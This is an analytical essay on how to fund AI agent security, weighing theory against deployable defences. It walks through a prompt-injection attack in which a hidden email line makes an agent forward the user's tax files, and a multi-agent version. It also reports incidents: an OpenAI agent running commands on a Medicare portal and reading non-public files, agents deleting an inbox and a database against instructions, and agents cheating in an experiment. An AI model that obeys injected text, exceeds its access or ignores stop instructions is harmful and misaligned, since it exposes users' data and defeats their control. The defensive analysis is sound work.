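# Basic research or operational tools first: setting priorities for the security of AI agents

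## What agent security is, and what separates research from tools

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code runner, that takes actions toward a goal with little supervision. For example, an agent can book a flight instead of just explaining how to book one. Agent security is the effort to keep attackers from hijacking or misusing agents, and to protect other people and systems from what agents do. It borrows much from older computer security, but its best-known problem, prompt injection, got its name only in 2022. Meanwhile, companies and private users have kept giving agents more work. Funders and laboratories therefore have to decide how much to spend on understanding the problem and how much on defences that people can use now.

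### The parts of an agent

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe an agent as hybrid software. It combines a large language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, with ordinary software called the scaffold, which supplies memory and tools. Retrieval tools bring information in (search the web, open a file), and execution tools change something outside (send an email, run a command). The model cannot use these tools by itself, so it writes a request. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

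Agents differ in how much they do without a person's approval. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that starts at level 0, where the system only recommends. At level 2 it carries out parts of a job but stops for approval at critical points, and at level 3 it plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human intervention. The same model can run at a low level in one product and at level 3 in another, because the scale measures how much authority the designers gave the system.

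Definitions of agent security differ in scope. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency, covers attacks through the data a model encounters, backdoors planted in the model, and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with. It excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) covers that use too, under three pillars of protecting the agent, protecting what its user entrusted to it, and defending everyone else against purpose-built malicious agents.

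### One email, step by step

Prompt injection is text placed in something an agent reads, such as a web page or email, that the agent then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sketches a case with tax documents. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. An attacker sends the user an email. Somewhere in it, perhaps in white type on a white background, is a sentence telling any assistant to find the user's tax documents and forward them to an outside address.
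2. The user, who has not opened the message, asks the assistant to go through the unread mail and summarise the key points.
3. The scaffold calls the email tool and pastes the messages, the attacker's among them, into the model's input alongside the user's request.
4. The model writes its next action. Normally that is a summary. If the attack works, it is a search for tax files and then a command to send them.
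5. The scaffold carries out the command with the user's own login, so the mail server has no reason to refuse.

The attacker never learns a password or breaks into a machine. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* documents a real case, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data with a single crafted email.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things the theft needs at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An email account supplies all three. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, although the injected text can still spoil the summary. A person can also stop the theft. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, which helps if the user reads the request before approving it.

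### Why a model has trouble telling orders from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the programmer's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate channel for data. The scaffold joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the mailbox into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

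Before a model can process a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional model has one embedding per token, so the word "send" enters in the same form whether it comes from the user or from an attacker. The model has to infer from context whether to follow the word as an instruction or only process it as data. To help, developers put markers around outside text and add labels showing who wrote what. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The markers are tokens in the same stream, and an attacker can often forge them.

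Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. One step of their proof imagines an ideal guesser who receives a single internal representation from the model and must say whether it came from a trusted instruction or from untrusted content. If both are equally likely, the lowest error rate anyone can reach is

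error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible guesser still goes wrong 5 times in 100, and the error disappears only at exactly 1.

The raw embeddings of orders and data must overlap, because orders and data share words. In the deeper layers, where each representation also depends on the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap but do not show that it must be large. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention inside a model of this design, but it allows for a model that an attacker fools one time in a million.

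The theorem also does not apply to software outside the model that decides which actions to allow. A system-level defence uses such software to enforce security rules and treats the model as untrusted. For example, a rule that the assistant may send attachments only to the user's known contacts holds whatever the model writes. Because such a rule is ordinary code, it can sometimes carry a formal guarantee, which is a proof that a system keeps a stated property under stated assumptions. Here the assumptions would include that the contacts are honest and control their own accounts.

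### When the other party is also an agent

Suppose the user's accountant is on that list of contacts, and the accounting firm runs its own agent, which exchanges papers with clients' assistants. The firm's agent and the user's assistant form a multi-principal system, a set of interacting agents that act for different people or organisations. The attacker sends the firm's agent a message containing injected text that makes it ask the user's assistant for last year's tax papers. The assistant receives a routine request from a permitted contact over an authenticated channel, so it sends the papers, and the firm's agent passes them on to the attacker.

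*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, proposes identifying which failures are new to these systems by removing the relation between the agents and seeing what happens to the failure. If the attacker could have got the papers just as easily by writing to the client's assistant directly, the failure is inherited from the single agent. If the direct attack sometimes works but going through the accountant's agent works more often, the interaction has amplified the failure. The troubling case is an assistant that refuses every stranger and gives in only to the accountant's agent, because a test of the assistant alone would have found nothing wrong. Other failures cannot occur in a lone agent, such as two sellers' agents colluding on a price without anybody having hijacked either of them.

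The other new thing is that there may be nobody in charge of the whole system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, sort deployments by the governance that the interacting agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several may have agreed on common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. When one company controls every agent, its security team can read every log and switch off every agent. In the accountant's case, the firm has the record of the malicious message, but the client's side has only the record of a reasonable request. Investigators would need both records to work out what happened, and preventing a repeat may take shared standards for agent identity, which neither side can set alone. Research has been slow to address this problem. Shahriar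 and colleagues reviewed 274 papers on agents and security and found that the field was still predominantly concerned with single agents.

### Foundational research and operational tools

Foundational, or basic, research mainly produces general understanding, such as a theory, an impossibility result or a new security primitive (a building block for other defences, as encryption is). An operational tool is a defence or practice that an organisation running agents can adopt now. Examples are permission systems, monitors, sandboxes that confine an agent to a sealed-off environment, and incident playbooks that set out who does what after an attack. Pant and colleagues' theorem is clearly research and a confirmation button is clearly a tool, but a lot of work is harder to place.

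In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the American political scientist Donald Stokes classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it has a use in view. He rejected the usual picture of a line running from basic to applied research. Niels Bohr's work on the atom sought only understanding, and Thomas Edison's work on electric light sought only a practical use. Louis Pasteur sought both, since he worked on practical problems of spoilage and disease and helped to found microbiology in the process. Most of what is called basic research in agent security is of Pasteur's kind. Pant and colleagues, for example, start from defences that keep breaking and end with advice on how to build systems.

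Stokes's questions concern the purpose of research, while technology readiness levels, which NASA devised and many funders have adopted, measure how mature a technology is. Level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles, level 3 that they have a proof of concept, level 4 that the technology works in a laboratory, level 7 that a prototype works in real operating conditions, and level 9 that the technology has worked successfully in actual use.

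Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces a call for proposals in four areas. One of them, the science of agent networks, is near the bottom, beside the theorem. This area covers how large populations of agents behave and fail, which nobody can yet predict or measure well.

ASIDE, a method from Zverev and colleagues, is further along. They rotate the embedding of every data token by a fixed angle, so that "send" in an email has a different numerical form from "send" in an instruction, and then fine-tune the model to use the difference. They tested this on open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, in single exchanges without tools. On one benchmark of ready-made injections, it lowered the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, from 14.7% to 4.9%. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence,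 is a harder test.

The British funding agency ARIA works in the middle of the scale. It wants agents to be able to deal securely with other agents that may be hostile. *Scaling Trust* (2026), its set of answers for applicants, puts the technology at about level 3 to 5 and the programme's target at level 7.

OpenAI's work on Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, reached users while it was still producing new findings. The company trained a language model to attack the agent. This model could try an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, read a trace of its reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before committing to it. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI then trained the agent against these attacks and shipped the result to all Atlas users. The company's Lockdown Mode, by contrast, contains hardly any new science. Willison explains in *30 posts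 tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that it limits the network requests that could carry stolen data out of ChatGPT, and that it was reaching personal accounts in June 2026.

| Work | Seeks understanding? | Use in view? | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseparability theorem (Pant and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, at a distance | 1–2 |
| Science of agent networks (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes, broadly | 1–2 |
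| ASIDE (Zverev and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | 3–4 |
| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | In part | Yes | 3–5, aiming for 7 |
| Automated attacker and retrained Atlas agent (OpenAI) | In part | Yes | 8–9 |
| Lockdown Mode (Willison) | No | Yes | 9 |

Only ARIA gives a level for its own work. The other levels are estimates based on how far each project has got, and most could arguably be a step higher or lower. Nichols and colleagues had the same difficulty labelling each item on their map as an open problem, a research need, an engineering need or a communication need, and they call the labels approximate. For example, they file a standard list of an agent's components under engineering, but they also ask researchers to work out which information on the list would serve which security goal.

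A high level on the scale also doesn't guarantee safety. The scale was made for things like spacecraft parts, which don't operate among attackers looking for weaknesses. Anthropic's rule about which web addresses Claude may open was already in a live product when Ayush Paul found a way around it, as Willison reports.

### How widely agents are in use

In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue say they are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Coding agents are being scaled by 31% of the larger organisations. These figures are based on managers' descriptions of their own companies, and don't show how many agents are running or how much they are allowed to do. Suppliers' figures give some sense of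 volume. Perplexity (2026) reports millions of users of its agent systems and thousands of business customers.

Companies still use agents fairly cautiously. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found two main patterns. Agents for internal use write code or do research, and a person or a program checks the output. Agents that deal with customers follow narrow scripts under strict guardrails. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding, where one agent assigns sub-tasks to others. Private users are less careful. They run broad assistants such as OpenClaw without anyone's approval, and these assistants have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

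The email attack is thus already a problem, while the accountant's case is mostly a problem for the next few years. Google DeepMind expects millions of agents from different organisations to deal with one another soon. Human approval is also becoming less common. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which software does most of the approving, the default for new sessions on most plans of its coding agent. However, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among those who responded to NIST that security worries are holding back adoption.

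Money, time and people who understand both language models and computer security are limited, so a researcher who spends a year on the theory of agent networks can't spend it hardening a browser. Tools can help sooner. A permission system protects an agent as soon as somebody installs it, though it may need replacing when the next kind of agent arrives. A theory may improve many systems for decades, but only after engineers build on it. Nobody knows how long the research lag, the time between a research result and its use in deployed systems, will be for agent security, so funders have to divide their budgets without that information.

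## The case for funding foundational research first

In June 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners offered researchers up to $10 million to study how very large numbers of AI agents interact. The partners are Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt), the Cooperative AI Foundation (a British charity), ARIA, and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The funders are betting that people need to understand networks of agents before they can secure them. Four arguments support this view, though they are stronger for some kinds of research than for others.

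### The call and its terms

The full text of the call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, sets out four research areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: realistic, reproducible environments in which agents built on the most capable models can interact for long periods, with tools, memory and budgets.
- The science of agent networks: how the behaviour of a group arises from its members, how groups fail, and how to detect abilities or goals that no single member has.
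- Agent infrastructure: stress-testing and strengthening the systems by which agents prove who they are, build reputations and make binding commitments.
- Oversight and control: detecting collusion, tracing a failure back to the agents that caused it, and intervening.

The funders expect work in the later areas to build on work in the earlier ones. They emphasize testbeds because researchers have trouble comparing results without them.

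A companion page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, sets out the rules for applicants. Researchers could ask for up to $300,000 for a pilot or exploratory study, or $300,000 to $1 million for a more ambitious one, and projects last one to two years. The fund would cover ten of the largest grants. A university or other non-profit must lead each project, though companies may join as partners. Schmidt Sciences funds its projects one year at a time and reviews the team's progress before deciding on the next year.

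The funders exclude work on the safety of single agents, including defences against prompt injection, jailbreaks and malicious web content. The call therefore covers the attack that goes through the accountant's agent but not the email attack on one user's assistant. The funders also exclude any solution that needs one party to control all the agents, because no such party exists in the deployments they care about. They don't fund product development, work that mainly makes agents more capable, or purely conceptual or policy work. They accept simple game-theory models only if the applicant has a credible way of extending the results to realistic agents.

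Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders promised decisions for the autumn. As of early December 2026, no announcement of awards had appeared.

For the MIT Technology Review article *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*, Heaven (2026) asked Rohin Shah and James Fox what $10 million could achieve when Google DeepMind's own research teams have far larger budgets. Shah directs the company's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and Fox leads the Science of Trustworthy AI programme at Schmidt Sciences. Shah answered that the money should start research outside the companies, since academics can look further ahead and take up work that industry isn't focused on. Shah said the main problem is that multi-agent safety hardly exists yet as a research field, and thought it would be a few more months before enough agents were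 at work throughout the economy for the risks to become a real concern. According to the funding call, which supports Fox's programme, markets will solve some of these problems but not others.

Shah's remark about the missing field is a bit too strong. Yang and colleagues found 197 works to survey on the security of multi-agent systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded multi-agent research since 2021, including a postdoctoral post that helped a new Oxford laboratory get started. The Foresight Institute, in another call on multi-agent security, its *Request for Proposals*, favors practical implementations over purely theoretical approaches. The June call cites work on interacting programs from the 1980s. But researchers lack a common set of testbeds and measures for large groups of modern agents, so it is hard to check one team's findings against another's. A $10 million fund could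 plausibly supply these testbeds and measures.

### Designing tools for failures that nobody can predict

The most direct argument for research goes like this:

1. To design a defence, an engineer has to know roughly what the failure looks like, and has to be able to measure whether the defence made it rarer.
2. Groups of agents can fail in ways that do not show up when engineers test each agent alone.
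3. Nobody can yet predict or measure those group failures well.
4. So money that goes to tools now will buy defences against the wrong failures, or defences that nobody can evaluate.

There is decent evidence for the claim about groups. In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems. The agents developed specialised roles, and some started to cheat while others worked against the cheating. Testing one of these agents alone would have given a developer little reason to expect this division.

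Google DeepMind says it cannot yet predict, measure or monitor the points at which new group behaviour appears. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible combinations. A group of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 trios, any of which might be colluding. Schmidt Sciences notes that some existing definitions of collective agency, meaning a group that acts as if it had goals of its own, require too many observations and interventions to apply in practice. Other definitions rely on abstractions that are hard to identify in a real system.

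Engineers can often defend against a failure without knowing what it looks like, and the case for funding foundational research first is weak where it assumes otherwise. Many useful tools limit the damage whatever the cause. A daily spending cap of $50, for example, limits the owner's losses to $50 a day whether the agent fell for an injection, joined a cartel or made a mistake. Logs, sealed-off environments and caps on how fast an agent may act work in the same way, and an organisation can install them without any theory of agent networks.

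However, a limit of this kind can backfire when it applies to a whole population. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that ended trading for the day after a 7% fall. It was triggered twice in its first week, apparently because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator suspended it. A rule that freezes a marketplace when its agents behave strangely might well backfire in the same way, whereas a spending cap on one agent is unlikely to, because it barely affects the others. The June call includes a request for research on circuit breakers and limits on action rates for unstable networks.

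This argument therefore applies to fewer failures than it first seems to. It is weak for failures that a group inherits from its members, such as an injection that would have worked on the assistant directly, because tools for single agents already address those. It is strong for collusion, cascades and other failures that exist only in the group. In the experiment with 100 agents, the researchers discovered the cheating by running the agents and watching them, without needing a theory first. This suggests that, even for group-only failures, testbeds have a better claim to early funding than formal definitions of collective agency do.

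### How one result can redirect later work

A better argument for theory comes from ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), which says that one impossibility result "can eliminate an entire design space" and that a new primitive can make possible things nobody had imagined. It also says that improving tools by trial and error without theory is guesswork.

The argument depends on four assumptions: builders are putting money into several designs, at least one of those designs cannot do what they want, a proof can establish this sooner or more cheaply than years of failed attempts, and builders will notice the proof and move their money.

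Computing has a precedent for this. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved a limit on how computers can agree on something, such as whether a payment went through, by sending each other messages. If messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others ever reach agreement. Designers stopped looking for such a procedure and instead assumed limits on message delays or let the computers make random choices. Banks and data centres now run on systems built this way.

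In the same decade, Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. His result had much less effect. Companies kept building virus scanners, and they were right to, because a scanner that catches most viruses is useful. Pant and colleagues' theorem about language models looks more like Cohen's result, because it doesn't rule out a model that attackers almost never fool, so it gives developers no reason to stop trying to build one.

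A rough calculation shows when research of this kind pays for itself. Let B be the money that builders plan to spend on a design, q the chance that the design cannot work, r the chance that a research project proves this if it is true, and s the share of the money that the builders have not yet spent and would in fact move elsewhere. Then

expected saving = q × r × s × B

Suppose that B is $20 million, q is 30%, r is 10% and s is 50%. The expected saving is $300,000, which equals the largest grant in the lower tier of the June call, so a project with a grant of that size would just break even. If the proof arrives when builders have only 10% left to redirect, the saving falls to $60,000. If the industry as a whole is putting $2 billion into the design, the saving at the original 50% is $30 million. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the value of new primitives and any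 harm that a better design would prevent. But it does show that impossibility results are worth a lot when they apply to something expensive that people have only just started to build.

That condition probably holds for agents that act for different organisations, because companies have built few such systems. It holds less well for browser agents and coding agents, which already have millions of users. Developers of those agents would mostly learn from a proof that they should add a system-level defence, and many already know that.

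ARIA funds theory, tools and a live contest between agents at the same time, so its remark about impossibility results supports including theorists in a programme, but not funding theory first. A funder who wants to fund theory first needs another reason, such as that theory takes a long time and nobody can speed it up later.

### Research that cannot be hurried

In a 2014 essay on when to do work that reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed work that has what he calls serial depth. Each stage of such work must be complete before the next can begin, just as the ninth floor of a skyscraper must be built before the tenth. If a risk calls for a lot of new and deep research, there may be many stages, and a funder who waits until the danger is close cannot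 make up the time by hiring more people.

A simple formula makes the point clearer. Let S be the years that a project needs for stages that have to follow one another, P the person-years of work that a team can divide up, and N the number of researchers. The project takes

T = S + P/N

years. With S at 4 and P at 12, three researchers need eight years and twelve need five. With 120 researchers the project still takes a little over four years. If the danger arrives in three years, no budget is large enough, and the only remedy was to start earlier.

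A team that wants to build a monitor for collusion first needs a simulated market in which agents can collude. It then has to watch how collusion arises, find a measure that separates it from ordinary trading, design the monitor, and test it against agents that try to hide their collusion. The four research areas in the June call follow roughly this order. If each project took one to two years and had to wait for one in the previous area to finish, the whole sequence would take four to eight years. The funders are starting all four areas at once and encouraging the testbed teams to work with the others, which should shorten the wait but cannot remove it.

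Ord's essay gives this argument only limited support, though. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of any other effect in the essay, and the business examples Ord knew of suggested that work needs a head start of a couple of years at most. Ord also described an opposing effect, called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early research may address the wrong problem, or one that somebody else would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later. For the following decade, Ord mostly advised leaving specific research for later and concentrating on choosing a direction, improving skills and organisations, and bringing in more people and money.

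In 2014 Ord was thinking about a danger some 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. Agents are now in use and researchers can study them directly, so nearsightedness is a much smaller problem. It remains a problem for large networks of agents from different organisations, which are still rare. A team that simulates such a network in 2027 has to guess what the agents of 2030 will be like.

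Ord later added an argument for early research that came from Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nobody knows when a danger will arrive. One more project will make little difference if the danger comes late, after many people have worked on it, but will count for more if it comes early, when few have. It therefore makes sense to do some work as if the danger were close. Ord's more recent essay, *Broad Timelines*, applies similar thinking to AI as a whole and argues that uncertainty about dates should shape the collective portfolio of work.

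Another objection, which Ord could not have weighed in 2014, is that AI systems now do research themselves. They may greatly shorten a stage that consists of proving theorems or writing code, but they will probably do less to shorten one that consists of watching real markets of agents for six months.

Serial depth is a good reason to start certain projects early, and their start date matters more than the size of their budget. A testbed that five other projects need should begin now, even with a small team, while a study that needs only its own researchers can wait until the problem is clearer. Funders who rely on this argument should be able to name the stages and say which ones must wait for another.

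### Standards that harden

When agents from different companies interact, they need a shared protocol, which is a set of rules for the messages they exchange. The last of the four arguments is that these protocols are settling now and will be very hard to change later. If so, researchers need to work out what a safe protocol requires before the protocols settle.

The best-known statement of the general problem is the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to know what to change. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Communication networks are a good example. *Networking Research* (2018) counts only three generations of electric networks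 so far, the telegraph, the telephone and the Internet, and each took about half a century to go from invention to near-universal use. Hundreds of billions of dollars are invested in a single country's network, so people are reluctant to replace it.

David Clark, an MIT scientist who helped design the Internet, has a rule of thumb about when to write a standard, which Andrew Tanenbaum describes in the textbook *Computer Networks*. A new subject first attracts a wave of research. Some time later, companies discover it and a wave of investment follows. The right time to write a standard is between the two. People who write it during the research wave do not yet understand the subject and produce a bad standard. If they write it after the investment has begun, companies have already committed themselves to other methods and ignore it. If the two waves come very close together, there is too little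 time to write a good standard that companies will adopt.

Companies are already adopting agent protocols such as A2A, which Google launched in 2025 so that agents from different makers could work together. Schmidt Sciences says that these protocols tend to put usefulness ahead of security. Each company that adopts a protocol makes it more attractive to the next one, so an early leader is hard to displace. The funders conclude that safety cannot wait and that building a replacement for an established protocol is not very promising, so they ask researchers to test and strengthen the existing ones. This is sensible, but it concedes a lot, because it is too late to understand these protocols before they become standards.

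The Internet is the usual example of a system built without enough early attention to security. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists the designers' main goals, and security is not among them. By July 1992 Clark was telling the Internet's engineers that security was a critical problem. In the slides for that talk, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, Clark summarised the current plan as leaving security to the machines at the ends of the network, followed by the word "Pray." Organisations were already putting up firewalls and mail relays, which helped but broke the assumption that any machine could reach any other. Clark praised the engineers for building things that work but said they were bad at setting a long-term direction.

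The problem of identity shows how long such a gap can last. Woods (2026), in *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*, reports Clark's view that the Internet never fully solved it, which is why people can still send email under somebody else's name. Clark says that how agents will identify themselves is "still up for grabs". The case of the accountant's agent suggests why rushing to settle this would be a mistake. The client's assistant in that case knows exactly which agent it is dealing with and hands over the tax papers anyway. A standard that settled only identity would help investigators afterwards but would not have stopped the theft.

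Still, the history of the Internet only partly supports the idea of understanding first. In the 1980s its protocols competed with OSI, a complete framework that committees drew up in advance. The Internet's protocols, which became a standard after people had built a working network with them, won. If Clark's colleagues had waited for a theory of network security, a different network might have been adopted, and it might have been insecure too. In the 1992 slides, Clark also held that most security bugs are in implementations and not in the specification. This matters for agent standards because early theory about a protocol can't prevent a careless programmer from implementing it incorrectly.

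Collingridge also drew a less common lesson from the dilemma, that better forecasting is the wrong remedy because nobody can foresee the effects of a young technology well. Genus and Stirling list the alternatives Collingridge offered, including keeping several options open, making a technology less sensitive to error, and managing its entrenchment. All of these make mistakes easier to discover and correct. For an agent protocol, that could mean version numbers that let old and new agents work together for a while, credentials that the issuer can revoke within minutes, and encryption that engineers can replace without redesigning the rest of the protocol. Engineers already know how to build most of this.

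The lock-in may also be weaker than the funders fear. Clark thinks AI is not a "tippy" market, where a single product takes everything, because one person can use Claude while another uses Gemini. Clark expects competition to continue in verification systems as well. This argument is more convincing for chatbots than for protocols, because two agents that use different protocols can't do business unless somebody builds a translator between them.

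So the deadline is real, and research is worth funding before it passes, particularly on features that would be very expensive to add later. One is revocation, because a credential that nobody can cancel stays dangerous for as long as agents accept it. For other features, a funder may get more from making the protocols easy to change than from trying to get them right the first time.

### Two-year grants for a danger months away

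The June call has a timing problem. Shah expected the risks to become a real concern within a few months of June 2026. If the funders announce their awards in December and the first money arrives in January 2027, a one-year project will end in January 2028 and a two-year project in January 2029. Some projects at foreign institutions will start later, because Schmidt Sciences has to confirm that the institution counts as a charity under American law, and a new check can take up to 90 days. If Shah was right about the timing, agents will have been at work throughout the economy for at least a year before the first project is finished. Research that builds on those projects will take even longer. On this view, the funders described an emergency but responded with an ordinary academic grant. They also excluded prompt injection, the attack that agents face today.

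The best reply is that Shah's date marks when the danger begins to matter, and the danger will last more than a few months. If the number of interacting agents keeps growing for ten years, a good collusion monitor that is ready in 2028 would come too late for the first incidents but would still precede most of the agents that will ever run. The date may also be too early. Reid and colleagues found little deliberate coordination between agents outside coding. If companies stay that cautious for another year or two, the first projects could finish before agents from different organisations interact on a large scale.

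Ord's essay expresses doubt about early research on specific problems but makes an exception for research that brings in more people, for instance by giving a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. Shah wants the money to create a field, and the rules allow teams to spend it on doctoral students and postdocs. If 20 projects each employ three people, about 60 researchers will know how to build and study networks of agents by early 2029, and some of them will go on to train others or work for the companies that run agents. That would be a fair return on $10 million even if half of the projects found nothing. The sum is also small next to what a laboratory like Google DeepMind spends, so it takes little away from work on tools.

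This answers the charge that the money is wasted and is a good argument for starting the research now. It doesn't show that research should come before tools, because a company whose agents are attacked in the spring of 2027 will get nothing from a project that has only just started. The funders could shorten the wait by asking the testbed teams to release a rough version within a few months, since the other three areas depend on the testbeds. The published rules require yearly reports but set no date for a first release.

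## The case for building operational tools first

People who want to fund tools ahead of basic research care most about what a company can install before the next attack. Refael Angel of the security company Akeyless welcomed the June 2026 call, but warned that safety researchers can overlook dull problems that already exist. Akeyless sells software that manages passwords and keys for machines, so it stands to gain if people take the warning seriously. But academics with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions.

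On this view, agents mostly fail in ways security engineers have seen before. Somebody gives a program more access than its job requires, leaves a password where any process can read it, or keeps logs that nobody checks. The remedies are known, so money and staff should go to putting them in place, and researchers should then study whatever still fails. Supporters argue that agents are already doing harm, that organisations leave known defences unused, and that researchers learn which questions matter from defences in daily use.

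### The harm so far

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) follows the case through emails and messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It submitted commands through the page where the public requests reports, which requires no password, and the server ran them. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had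 reached patient records.

Nobody had hijacked this agent, and two ordinary safeguards could have stopped it. The web form should have checked what visitors sent so that they couldn't run commands on the server, which is one of the oldest practices in web security. OpenAI could also have monitored the agent while it worked, since its failed attempt at the first agency was a warning sign.

A third safeguard, a working procedure for reporting incidents, would have shortened the delay that followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of past runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first noticed it almost 36 hours later. The agency could easily have routed such messages straight to its security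 centre, which works around the clock.

The Binance theft did far more damage. Hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

1. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom.
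2. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several interviews with a company that did not exist. The last step was a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers. In four minutes they emptied five wallets of 233 million units of XRP, a cryptocurrency, and then moved on to bitcoin and others.

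Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its job requires, is the safeguard most relevant to the AI tool. A tool that the attackers could use from one engineer's laptop should not have been able to help them take over a wallet developer's machine. Neither Constantin nor The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) explains how the tool did this, so it is unclear whether narrower permissions would have been enough. An hourly limit on what the signing service could transfer might have helped regardless of what the tool did, if the attackers could not change the limit. The Korea Times also reports that Binance had to build new procedures for revoking authorisations during the attack, which slowed its response. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. A company can write and rehearse such procedures in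 advance.

Only part of the loss should be counted as a failure of agent security. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the new element was the victim's own AI tool and that the other steps needed no AI.

A smaller incident shows the difference between asking an agent to behave and preventing it from misbehaving. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) describes how an agent belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, began deleting her whole inbox. It continued despite many attempts to stop it, until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down. Earlier, in July 2025, an agent from the startup Replit had deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to. An instruction is only part of the model's input, and the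 model may not follow it. If the scaffold holds every deletion until the user confirms it, or moves deleted mail to a folder that the agent can't empty, the protection works whatever the model does.

Criminals also use their own agents to attack other people's systems. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that such attacks had risen markedly since September. It judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This supports spending on ordinary defences, but it is little help in deciding how to protect an organisation's own agents from injection.

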